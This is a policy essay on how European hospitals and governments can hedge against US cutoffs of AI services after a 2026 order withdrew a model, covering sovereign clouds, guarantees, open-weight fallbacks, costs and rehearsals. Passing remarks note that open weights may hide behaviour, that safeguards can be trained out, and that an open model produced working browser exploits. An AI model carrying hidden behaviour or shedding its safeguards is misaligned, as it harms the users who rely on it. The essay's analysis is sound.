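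Another licence, with no stated end date, covers telecommunications, cloud storage, cybersecurity and office software. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thought it showed that the US government wanted to avoid strengthening the European movement for digital sovereignty. If he is right, the government's concern for American technology exports gave the court some protection that its contracts could not. But the licence does not cover the individually sanctioned judges and prosecutors, and the government can withdraw it.

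European law could help with some of this. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions, and Belgium has called for EU blocking measures to protect the court. Such a rule would be much more useful against a company like AXA, which by Prost's account had a choice, than against an American cloud company, which would have to break either US or EU law.

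### What providers can promise

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which give customers more control over where their data sits and who runs the machines. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into three tiers.

In the simplest tier, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds elsewhere. In the middle tier, a local company runs the American technology. France has two such ventures: S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a weaker version because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, although its staff live in the EU. The most isolated systems run on the customer's premises, disconnected from the provider's network and sometimes from the internet.

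Microsoft has added promises to its technical controls. It says it will challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Microsoft and Amazon also promise compensation if they break European privacy law by disclosing data. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably treat these pledges as an admission that the companies remain under American jurisdiction despite their technical controls.

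| Offer | Effect on a cutoff | Effect on a data demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Europe, run by the American company | None by itself | None by itself |
| Keys held by the customer | None | Prevents disclosure of readable stored records, but not of text the service is processing |
| European subsidiary with European staff | May delay it and make it harder to hide | May delay or reveal it; the parent is still American |
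| Local operator using American technology | Delays it until missing updates or support matter | Prevents it, if the American company cannot reach the data |
| Disconnected system | Delays it, possibly for a long time | Prevents it, if the isolation is real |
| Pledge to litigate | Delays it only if a judge suspends the order; otherwise reveals it | May delay or narrow it; a secrecy order may still hide it |
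| Copy of the code in Switzerland | Shortens the interruption, if partners can run the code | None |
| Compensation | None | None; it pays afterwards, if the customer finds out |

Nothing in the table prevents a cutoff. Chavez says the same of sovereign clouds in general, though he thinks they can slow a cutoff and give the customer grounds to challenge it.

The delay gained from a pledge to litigate is hard to predict. Suppose a judge suspends a cutoff order 30 per cent of the time, and the case then takes 40 weeks. The delay would average 12 weeks, but Hospital B would have a 30 per cent chance of getting 40 weeks, enough time to switch, and a 70 per cent chance of getting almost none. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", a promise it could keep even if it lost every case.

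To use the Swiss copy of the code, the partners would also need people who know how to run it, data centres to run it in, and somebody to fix security holes once Microsoft's engineers could no longer help. American export controls can apply to American technology abroad, so the partners might need a legal opinion before using the code. The code would be no use to the hospital without the model's weights, and a developer that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to leave a copy in a vault for its customers.

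A disconnected system avoids that problem if it contains the weights. Microsoft offers a product that can run certain workloads disconnected for a time. But Meinhardt and colleagues cite doubts about how isolated some of these systems really are. A system that never connects to its maker also doesn't receive the new models that were the hospital's reason for wanting an American provider.

### Promises under pressure

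A company can change a voluntary commitment by publishing a new one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development.

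A reasonable argument for this is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But competition was foreseeable, and a pledge to pause is most valuable when a company has strong reasons not to pause, which is the commitment problem again. A hospital that had chosen Anthropic because of the pledge would have had no contractual right to object.

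Commercial plans can be equally fragile. OpenAI promoted data-centre projects abroad as a way for countries to gain sovereign AI, then unilaterally shelved its British one. Government policy is no more stable. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed leading developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, then introduced a voluntary form of review in June 2026.

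Washington has nevertheless accepted some lasting limits on its access to data. In 2006 *The New York Times* revealed that the Treasury was collecting European payment messages from SWIFT. Allied governments then won European oversight of each request and limits on the data the Treasury took. A later executive order, which the next president could repeal, created a court to review complaints about American surveillance. That order underpins the current agreement on transatlantic data transfers. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the agreement in 2025, but an appeal was pending in July 2026.

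There are fewer precedents for limits on cutoffs. One is the US decision to stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals, though it did not cover cloud or AI services. More often, the US government has eased cutoffs case by case. For example, it temporarily let the Chinese company Huawei keep supporting existing networks, which helped Huawei's customers but gave nobody else a right to the same treatment.

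### Rules for the switch

American officials have promised sovereignty more readily than they have given assurances. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI "under your control" by adopting American technology, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. In his article that month, Chavez observed that the offer gave partners control over how they used the technology but no guarantee of uninterrupted access and no exit rights.

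After the June cutoff, he proposed rules to fill that gap by protecting allies and trusted partners that keep reciprocal security commitments. The rules would cover only critical infrastructure and essential public services. The US government could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights, or a serious security breach.

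In ordinary cases Washington would have to warn the partner, give it a chance to fix the problem, and name the law it was using. Naming the law would have made the ICC's email dispute much harder to sustain, because a provider could not pass off a government order as its own decision, or the reverse. Washington could cut off service completely only as a last resort, after milder steps such as slowing it. Systems that support health care and other essential services would keep running even then.

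For criminal investigations, Chavez proposes that the US government request data from foreign governments and critical-infrastructure operators directly, or through the operators' governments, instead of getting it from the provider without their knowledge. American prosecutors already have similar guidance from 2017. Intelligence agencies can't notify their targets, so for foreign-intelligence surveillance he would write the existing executive safeguards into law and protect the people who adjudicate complaints from political dismissal.

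Chavez would test the rules in deals under the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington supports selected technology exports, and eventually have Congress enact them. He objects mainly that the powers are permanent while the restraints on them are temporary. His plan deserves close scrutiny because it would help American companies keep foreign customers and he has held senior policy jobs at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, though many of the same rules would also benefit the hospital.

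The proposed rules might not have stopped the June order, because a government worried about a jailbreak could have called it a serious security breach and used the emergency track. But they would have required the government to justify excluding every foreigner and to choose the narrowest restriction that met the concern. If the hospital had been using Fable 5 for prescriptions, it would also have had a claim to continued service. Much would depend on who decided what counted as an emergency. If the Commerce Department decided for itself, the rules would bind it only when it chose not to declare one.

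In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Reiners (2026) proposes that the United States guarantee Europe access to its AI technology. Reiners thinks European fears are overblown. He regards the June order as a hasty response to a security scare, and argues that a White House intent on coercing allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. On this view, Washington would give up little by offering a guarantee, because it doesn't want to cut off Europe's access anyway.

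But the American government hasn't given the guarantee. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and got informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips. When Roberto Viola, the EU's top digital official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was access to American chips and models, but he got no promise of it. American officials may see no need to guarantee what they already intend to provide, or they may value the option of refusing.

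Consensus Drift gives a more sympathetic reason for the reluctance, which is that the United States should not have to supply a country that becomes hostile. Chavez's list of permitted grounds deals with that concern better than an unconditional guarantee would, but a future administration could interpret each exception too broadly.

### The Emirates' "ironclad" promise

The United Arab Emirates has received the kind of assurance Europe wanted, at least for chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed on security and governance terms with G42, an Emirati AI company. A later agreement between the American and Emirati governments added security standards, audits and joint oversight. The Trump administration promised continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates met the security terms, and in spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad".

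Chavez considers these arrangements the closest precedent for his rules, though the promise is narrower. It covers the supply of chips, so it would not necessarily keep a hosted model running. It is also a political assurance to one favoured buyer, with no statute behind it. Its advantage over the proposals for Europe is that someone in power has made it.

A buyer of chips is also less exposed to a broken promise. If Washington stopped deliveries, the Emirates could keep using the chips it had already installed while it disputed the decision. The hospital buys each answer as it needs it, so it has no stock to use in the meantime, and a broken promise would hurt it within minutes.

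### Changing who owns the provider

The European Commission took a different approach in June 2026, when it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a technology package. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The act would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require control of the full supply chain, free from interference by non-EU countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which in some cases would mean replacing a foreign service with a European one.

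In July 2026 the act was still a proposal that needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. It could exclude American companies from the middle levels, though the Commission would have some discretion to approve providers from outside Europe.

The case for ownership rules is that a company under American jurisdiction has to obey American orders whatever its contracts say. Europe can't change American law, but it doesn't need Washington's permission to change which companies its own agencies buy from.

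Chavez objects that a European-owned cloud may still use American chips, software, models and updates, any of which Washington can restrict. He warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return.

The objection is strongest for frontier models. If a European company resells an American model that runs on the developer's machines, changing the reseller's owner does not stop the developer from switching the model off. The objection is weaker for a European company that runs an open-weight model on chips it already owns. An American ban on new chips would then cause a gradual decline instead of a sudden stop, which would leave time to adjust. European ownership also helps with data, as long as no American company can access the files. The act would therefore do more for the hospital's stored records than for its access to the best available model.

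### Who pays for a broken promise?

Customers would notice if a cloud company abandoned its pledge to fight a cutoff order, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a lot to lose because they hold about 70 per cent of the European market. Keeping that pledge costs mainly legal fees. A company risks much less by breaking a promise to resist secret data demands, because the customer may never find out. A promise of compensation has the same weakness, and a company will pay compensation if the alternative is a criminal penalty.

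When a government breaks its word, much of the harm falls on others. If the US government broke its promise to the Emirates, Nvidia would lose sales and other buyers of American technology would become more nervous, but the officials responsible might face few consequences before they left office. The Emirates could at least retaliate by cancelling large orders, while Portugal would have to rely on the rest of the EU to put pressure on the US government.

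A statute would make it harder for a president to act, because he or she would have to persuade Congress to change it or risk defeat in court. But someone would need the right to bring the case. Under the June order, only Anthropic could apply for the licences its foreign customers needed, so a law meant to protect the hospital would have to give the hospital or Portugal the right to sue as well.

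## How can a dependent hedge, and what does leaving cost?

Even with a right to sue, the hospital would need some way to check prescriptions while a court considered its case, and it can arrange one in advance. A hedge limits the loss if the provider or its home state stops exercising restraint, while an exit ends the relationship. The cheapest hedge is a contract with a second provider. The next cheapest is an open-weight model that the hospital has already tested and can switch to. Running such a model every day on its own machines costs more. Several countries can also share computing capacity or, at far greater cost, train a frontier model together.

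| Hedge | Rough cost | Cutoff | Reading data | Altering behaviour | Withholding the best model | Hostile use of unreleased capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Staff time and a second contract | Helps, unless both stop at once | Makes it worse, because two companies get the notes | Comparing answers exposes some changes | Helps only if the second provider sells something better | No help |
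| Tested open-weight fallback | Staff time, stored weights and standby capacity | Helps | Helps only while in use | Gives a fixed model for comparison | Limits the gap to some months | Little help |
| Open-weight model on one's own hardware | Thousands of euros for a small model, millions for the largest | Helps until the chips need replacing | Prevents it for these records | Prevents silent changes, but not behaviour already hidden in the weights | Limits the gap to some months | Little help |
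| Pooled regional capacity | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Helps, unless a partner withdraws | Moves the risk to the partners | Moves the risk to the partners | Limits the gap to some months | Little help |
| Jointly trained frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | Helps, if the chips keep coming | Moves the risk to the partners | Moves the risk to the partners | Helps, if the project reaches the frontier | Helps with defence |

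An unused fallback doesn't protect the notes the hospital sends to the American provider every day. To protect them, the hospital has to run the model itself routinely. No option in the table would stop someone from using an unreleased model against the hospital's network. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection from basic security than from training a model.

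### What is a fallback worth?

Suppose a health ministry runs one prescription checker for all of a country's hospitals. It has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing the service. A cutoff lasts 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, and costs €200,000 a day. The expected loss is

0.1 × 18 × €200,000 = €360,000 a year.

A standby that preserves 80 per cent of the checker's function is worth up to €288,000 a year. A second American provider that works equally well is worth less, because a cutoff could hit every American provider at once. If half of all cutoffs did, its value would fall to €144,000.

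The hedges also overlap. Suppose the second American provider preserves 95 per cent of the function, more than the open-weight standby does. It is worth €171,000 a year on its own, and the two together are worth €315,000. Adding the American provider therefore gains only €27,000 a year for a ministry that already has the open-weight standby, while adding the standby gains €144,000 for one that already has the American provider.

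Nobody knows the chance of a cutoff, but the ministry can work out how high it must be to justify a standby. If the standby costs €100,000 a year, it pays for itself as long as the yearly chance is above about 3.5 per cent. Even a ministry that considers the events of June 2026 a freak occurrence might put the chance that high.

Rare, long cutoffs could matter more than 18-day ones. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that the service ends permanently, and that without a standby the ministry needs 39 weeks to install a substitute, as Hospital B did. That adds €546,000 a year to the expected loss, more than the short cutoffs do. The calculation covers only cutoffs, so it undervalues hardware that also protects patients' records.

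### Is the second provider really separate?

Companies that used Fable 5 through a large cloud platform lost it at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order bound Anthropic whichever cloud the model ran on. Buying the same model through two sellers therefore protects against a seller's failure, but not against an order to the developer. Two different models may also depend on the same company's cloud. The hospital needs to ask each provider which companies it depends on, and which governments can give orders to those companies.

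Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In practice the other producing country is China, and European privacy law makes it hard for a hospital to send patients' notes there. A European company such as Mistral would at least have a different home state, though its model may be weaker.

The American government wants similar protection. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

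### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is a useful fallback only if it is good enough. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability, compared with its previous estimate of three. The present gap is about 8 points on the index, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

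*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and got a similar result. In June, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already reached 60, so a lag of a few months can still leave a substantial difference in quality.

These figures may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, the four-month gap is really seven or eight months. The post notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret,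 and some of those companies may serve degraded versions.

A lag of four or even eight months may not matter for discharge letters. A hospital that took a year to approve its prescription checker is probably using a model at least a year old, so today's open-weight models could be just as good. The hospital can check this by testing them on its own prescriptions.

Network defenders have more reason to worry about open models lagging behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. In July's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got about halfway on average, while the leading American models got almost to the end. Attackers can download the open models too. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks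 before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who lost access to the best closed models would face such attacks with no better tools than the attackers had.

### Storing a model and running it

Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is cheap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Running it is much more expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the weights at that precision. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more AI chips. At $30,000 a chip, the price used earlier for an H100, 64 would cost $1.9 million before servers, electricity and staff.

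Spread over four years, that is about $480,000 a year, clearly more than the €288,000 the standby is worth against short cutoffs. The ministry shouldn't buy such a machine just to keep it idle in case of an 18-day interruption. It might still buy one if it could use the chips every day, for instance to process records it doesn't want to send abroad.

A smaller model might be enough for a fallback. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A single hospital could run one for a few thousand euros, though perhaps not for every ward at once. Or it could store the weights and rent chips from a European company only when needed. But the company would have to reserve the chips for it in advance, because after a cutoff all its other customers would want chips at the same time.

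### Chinese weights and American chips

A hospital that replaces an American service with a Chinese open-weight model changes whom it depends on. The developer can't switch off or alter a copy the hospital has downloaded, or read what the hospital does with it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes foreign open models as significantly better for public purposes than foreign proprietary ones, because openness about weights and training data helps national projects learn from one another. But open weights may contain hidden behaviour, and anyone can train the safeguards out of them.

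The hospital also depends on future releases. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models, perhaps after somebody used one to attack Chinese targets. If the releases stopped while the best closed models kept improving at the same pace, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months after a year. That would be much less disruptive than losing a service overnight, and the hospital could use the year to find a replacement.

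The United States could interfere with this hedge too. In July 2026, reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models brought two public protests within three days, one in a letter on behalf of 179 start-up founders and companies and the other from a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The coalition argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with free models, were making the opposite case in Washington that week, though they may be sincere about the dangers.

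Woodward and Rogoyski infer that a fallback should consist of lawfully obtained weights stored locally, with enough computing power to run them. If a hospital's fallback relies on a download site or a hosted copy, the same government could cut off both the fallback and the main model. The founders' letter distinguishes a service that a foreign adversary's company operates from public weights that a customer runs at home. If American rules made the same distinction, a hospital could keep using the Chinese model it had stored.

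Chips are harder to replace. The hospital has to buy more as old ones fail or as models grow, and the best are American designs, so stored weights protect it for years at most.

### Sharing the cost

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled computing for a government's sensitive work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions more, and a staff able to test and operate models costs tens of millions a year. They call these forms of sovereignty attainable, unlike training a frontier model. Their strategy also includes negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing, investment in people and ordinary cyber security.

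Britain has bought much of this. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, centred on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But that machine draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country this well equipped must manage most of its remaining exposure through diplomacy.

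Smaller countries can share the fixed costs, such as engineers, security and the building. They save much less on standby chips, because an American cutoff order would hit all of them at once. If ten countries each needed 100 chips, they would need 1,000 together, whereas a few hundred might do if their emergencies came at different times. A shared centre can get round this if it uses the chips for scientific research in normal times and the members agree in advance to suspend that research during a cutoff. They also have to agree in advance who comes first if there still isn't enough capacity, because that would be hard to negotiate once the cutoff had begun.

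Delay can also waste much of the money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modelled data-centre finances and found that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. It considers how soon a centre can start running more important than energy prices or tax breaks. A regional group should therefore probably build where power is available soonest, even if some members would rather have the centre in their own country.

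### The $500 billion option

None of these hedges gives a country a frontier model if the United States decides to keep the best ones to itself. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written the weekend after the Fable 5 order, Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht proposes that the EU, Canada and Australia build one together, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, but warns that his numbers could be off by a lot and claims only the right order of magnitude.

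| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to soften political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up elsewhere | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and borrowed computers for the early stages | $25 billion |
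| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. $500 billion is a little under $1,000 for each of the roughly 520 million people in the EU, Canada and Australia, and Portugal's share would be about $10 billion. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht in June, reports that Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it would have reached about $600 billion by December.

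Leicht argues that if frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and if the United States cannot be relied on to share them, a country without one is at the mercy of those who have one. He sees no point in a cheaper "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington withholds the best models, the follower can't study or copy them, and second place won't help much anyway. If Washington keeps selling them, buying them is simpler.

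That argument doesn't cover short cutoffs like the one in June, when a follower's model would have been useful. Leicht allows for this in another essay, which suggests that European allies could keep a company like Mistral going as a joint fallback.

Even the full project would start out dependent on American chips, and on American coding agents until it had built its own. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold the equipment and materials that American chip companies need, chiefly to give Nvidia a reason to defend those chip sales in Washington. The threat could backfire, and the coalition couldn't use the same leverage to bargain for something else. The United States could also try to buy off members one at a time.

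Portugal would still depend on a project controlled by larger partners, whose governments might also disagree about who gets access. This arrangement would probably be an improvement, since Portugal would have a vote in the coalition and has none in Washington. But Portugal would still need many of the same checks on what the project did with its data.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share of a speculative project with no clear customers. That seems right for now, since a government that would not pay for a £2 million standby is unlikely to find billions for a frontier model.

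### Would it be better to stay dependent?

A country that can't afford independence can still choose its dependence deliberately. Chatham House uses "informed dependence" for countries that align themselves with one superpower. They should write down the terms, know what they are giving up, watch the risks and keep a way out in case circumstances change radically. Chatham House considers alignment a bet on the superpower, not a hedge. Countries that hedge should set aside emergency money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. But mixing suppliers takes expertise, and it may make the American, Chinese and European suppliers all suspicious.

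Leicht prefers deals in which a country hosts data centres for an American developer and gets access to its models on the same terms as the American market. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington to protect its contracts abroad. He acknowledges the main gap, which is that the June order would not have broken such a deal, because Americans ended up without access to Fable 5 too. Deals with Washington can also spread into other subjects. In December 2025 the US government brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain.

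Critics of sovereign AI argue that trying to escape dependence can deepen it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one part of the American technology supply to another. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its AI still runs on American chips, and it accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

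A country that runs open-weight models in its own data centre replaces a sudden risk with a gradual one, but it gains very little by running another American company's closed model there.

Leicht worries that governments will protect a weak national champion by pushing everyone to use it. He complains that French civil servants start meetings by struggling to log in to a domestic substitute for Zoom. An inferior AI model could do more damage by making whole industries less competitive. A national project can also disappoint slowly, and each year of spending makes it more embarrassing to stop. These are good reasons not to force hospitals to use a national model for everything, but they are much weaker objections to a fallback that hospitals use only in rehearsals and emergencies.

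### What has to move when a customer leaves

The connection to the model is often the easiest part to replace. Many services accept requests in a similar format, so an engineer might redirect the letter-writing program to another model in an afternoon. But the hospital has built a lot around how the old model tends to respond.

A dependent's prompts contain instructions that somebody added after a particular mistake. When it switches models, some of these instructions will be useless, and the new model will make mistakes that they don't cover. Agents are more easily disrupted because they take actions as well as write text. An agent that used to look up a patient's kidney results before checking a dose may skip that step under a new model, or look up the wrong patient. Engineers have to test every tool the agent can use, and what happens when one fails.

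If the hospital uses AI to search its records, it probably also has an index of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each document's meaning. Different embedding models produce incompatible numbers, so switching models means reprocessing the whole archive.

The hospital usually can't take its fine-tuning (further training on its own examples) to another provider, because the provider of a closed model keeps the fine-tuned weights. If the hospital kept its examples, it can train another model on them, but the old provider's terms may restrict this if the examples include answers generated by the old model.

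The hospital needs its own evaluation to know whether the new system works, such as several thousand past prescriptions on which pharmacists have marked every dangerous combination. The evaluation takes months to assemble and can be reused for any future model, so it is probably the best thing to prepare in advance. Hospital A could hardly have switched in two weeks without such an evaluation.

Staff also bring habits from the old system. Pharmacists may have learned to skim the old checker's warnings about blood thinners because it warns too often, but the same warning from a new checker might usually be right. They need time with the replacement before they rely on it, and somebody has to tell them which old shortcuts are now dangerous.

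### Rehearsing a cutoff

The hospital can start by running last month's prescriptions through the fallback model and comparing the results with the pharmacists' decisions. It can then run the fallback alongside its current model for a few weeks, sending only the current model's answers to the wards. But to find out whether it can switch, it has to block the connection to its main provider and work without it, first on one ward for a day and later across the hospital for a week.

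Engineers should block the connection to the old provider at the network instead of changing a setting in the program. This shows whether the fallback still needs the old provider for something nobody remembered, such as a login service or a filter that removes patients' names. A pharmacist should check every prescription by hand during the early rehearsals, so that a bad fallback doesn't hurt anyone.

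The hospital needs to decide beforehand what would count as failure, because people who have spent months on a fallback will be tempted to accept whatever it does. Suppose the current checker misses 10 in every 1,000 dangerous combinations. The hospital might accept a fallback that misses 15, but not one that misses 30. It should also limit how long the switch can take and how long a doctor can wait for an answer at the busiest hour.

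Some failures won't appear in the scores. If doctors give up and write letters by hand, or paste notes into a chatbot on their own phones, the fallback has failed even if its answers are excellent. It has also failed if the switch worked only because one engineer answered her phone on holiday. A rehearsal should also include the return to the main provider, since prescriptions checked in the meantime have to end up in the right records.

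Suppose an untested standby works only half the time when the ministry needs it. Its value then falls from €288,000 to €144,000 a year, the same as the second American provider's. If regular rehearsals raise the chance to 90 per cent, they add about €115,000 a year, which would justify four rehearsals a year at €20,000 each but not twelve. The ministry should also rehearse again whenever it changes its main system or the standby, because last year's success may have depended on a prompt or tool that has since changed.

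A successful rehearsal also makes the provider more careful, since it raises the share of business that the customer could withdraw. But the provider has to know about it. A hospital might reasonably tell its provider that it ran for a week without the service, without saying what went wrong.

### What firms and governments have done since June

Several large European companies were already using models from more than one country. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses China's DeepSeek and Qwen as well as several American and European models. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the software company Dataiku. The telecoms company Orange and ChapsVision, a French data-analysis company, also use a mix of models.

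A long list of suppliers is only weak evidence that a company is protected against a kill switch, though Raconteur takes it as protection. If Siemens uses Qwen for one job and an American model for another, losing the American model still stops the second job. The company is protected only if it can move that job to Qwen in time, and no published account shows whether it has tried. Companies also mix models for ordinary reasons, such as price.

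Most firms still choose technology providers on performance and value for money, according to analysts interviewed by Raconteur. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully localised infrastructure might be neither feasible nor desirable. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said that firms like SAP had a point, though supporters of European suppliers would accept some short-term pain to help those suppliers grow. Regulated industries such as finance and energy, and companies with valuable trade secrets, are more interested in sovereignty.

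Governments have begun to leave some American suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, is moving away from Palantir, the data-analysis company it turned to after the terrorist attacks of 2015. It had renewed Palantir's contract for three years in December 2025, which gives some idea of how long an orderly exit takes. An intelligence agency can't stop analysing its data while it installs a replacement, so it has to run two systems and depend on both suppliers for a time.

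The European Commission has set aside €180 million for sovereign cloud contracts, for itself and other EU bodies, over up to six years. Spread over the full six years, that is €30 million a year, which is enough to give European companies a demanding customer but far too little to pay for a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of one cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion.

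EU law has also made it cheaper to leave a cloud provider. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a customer has to give at most two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. Providers can charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can charge nothing. The law probably covers many hosted AI services, but it lets providers keep their trade secrets, so the hospital probably can't take a fine-tuned closed model with it.

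Hospital B spent most of its 39 weeks finding, testing and installing a substitute, so switching charges would have been a small part of its problem. The Data Act could spare it a switching fee and perhaps a dispute over its files, but the hospital would still have to do that work before a cutoff to avoid the overtime.

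## What did earlier dependents find when they inspected foreign technology?

Long before AI, some governments tried to check foreign machines that they had bought but could not fully examine. Switzerland tested a suspect encryption machine, Britain had a team read the source code of Chinese telecoms equipment, and the European Union appointed an overseer to watch American analysts search payment records. They all learned something, but often not what they most wanted to know.

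### Testing machines that were built to pass

For decades Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Miller's (2020) Washington Post article, *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Miller drew on the two agencies' own internal histories, which present the operation as a triumph. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) then held its own inquiry. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the CIA history as authentic but identifies mistakes in its details about Switzerland.

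The arrangement began in 1951 with a "gentlemen's understanding" between American intelligence and Boris Hagelin, the company's founder (National Security Archive, 2020). Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's syndicated copy of Miller's article. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's codebreaking agency. In 1970 the CIA and its German partner bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. The company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else.

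A manufacturer can rig an encryption machine by making its random numbers repeat. Many of these machines add a stream of apparently random numbers to the letters of a message. If the next number is 5, the machine turns H, the 8th letter, into the 13th. If the stream later repeats, the same 5 turns K, the 11th letter, into the 16th. An eavesdropper who subtracts 13 from 16 gets 3, the distance between H and K, without knowing the 5. With enough repeated text, a code-breaker can work out both messages. But if the stream repeats only after a million numbers, a customer who tests the first 100,000 won't see the repetition.

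The two agencies planned for such tests. They agreed that the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, easy to pass off as mistakes. A customer therefore learned very little from a clean result on those tests.

### Why suspicious customers kept buying

Some customers were suspicious. Syria complained about its machines, and Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, went to Damascus several times and apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. Crypto fired him in 1977, after the NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages.

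During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina became convinced that its Crypto AG cipher machines had exposed its communications to Britain. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who secretly worked with the CIA. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old device for scrambling speech, but that their main Crypto machine was "unbreakable". They kept buying the company's machines. Widman's story explained the leak and spared them the expense of replacing all their equipment, and they had only the company's own expert to ask.

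Iran's suspicions grew after 1986, when President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages so precisely that he revealed the Americans could read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines too. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months. But Bühler didn't know the machines were rigged, so he couldn't reveal it. Iran released him for $1 million and resumed buying Crypto machines almost immediately.

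Nobody has published the Iranian government's reasons. It may have thought that Bühler's ignorance cleared the company, or it may have had no better supplier. Changing suppliers might not have helped, because the CIA later secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. Many poorer countries never got round to replacing their machines, and more than a dozen countries were still using Crypto products in 2020.

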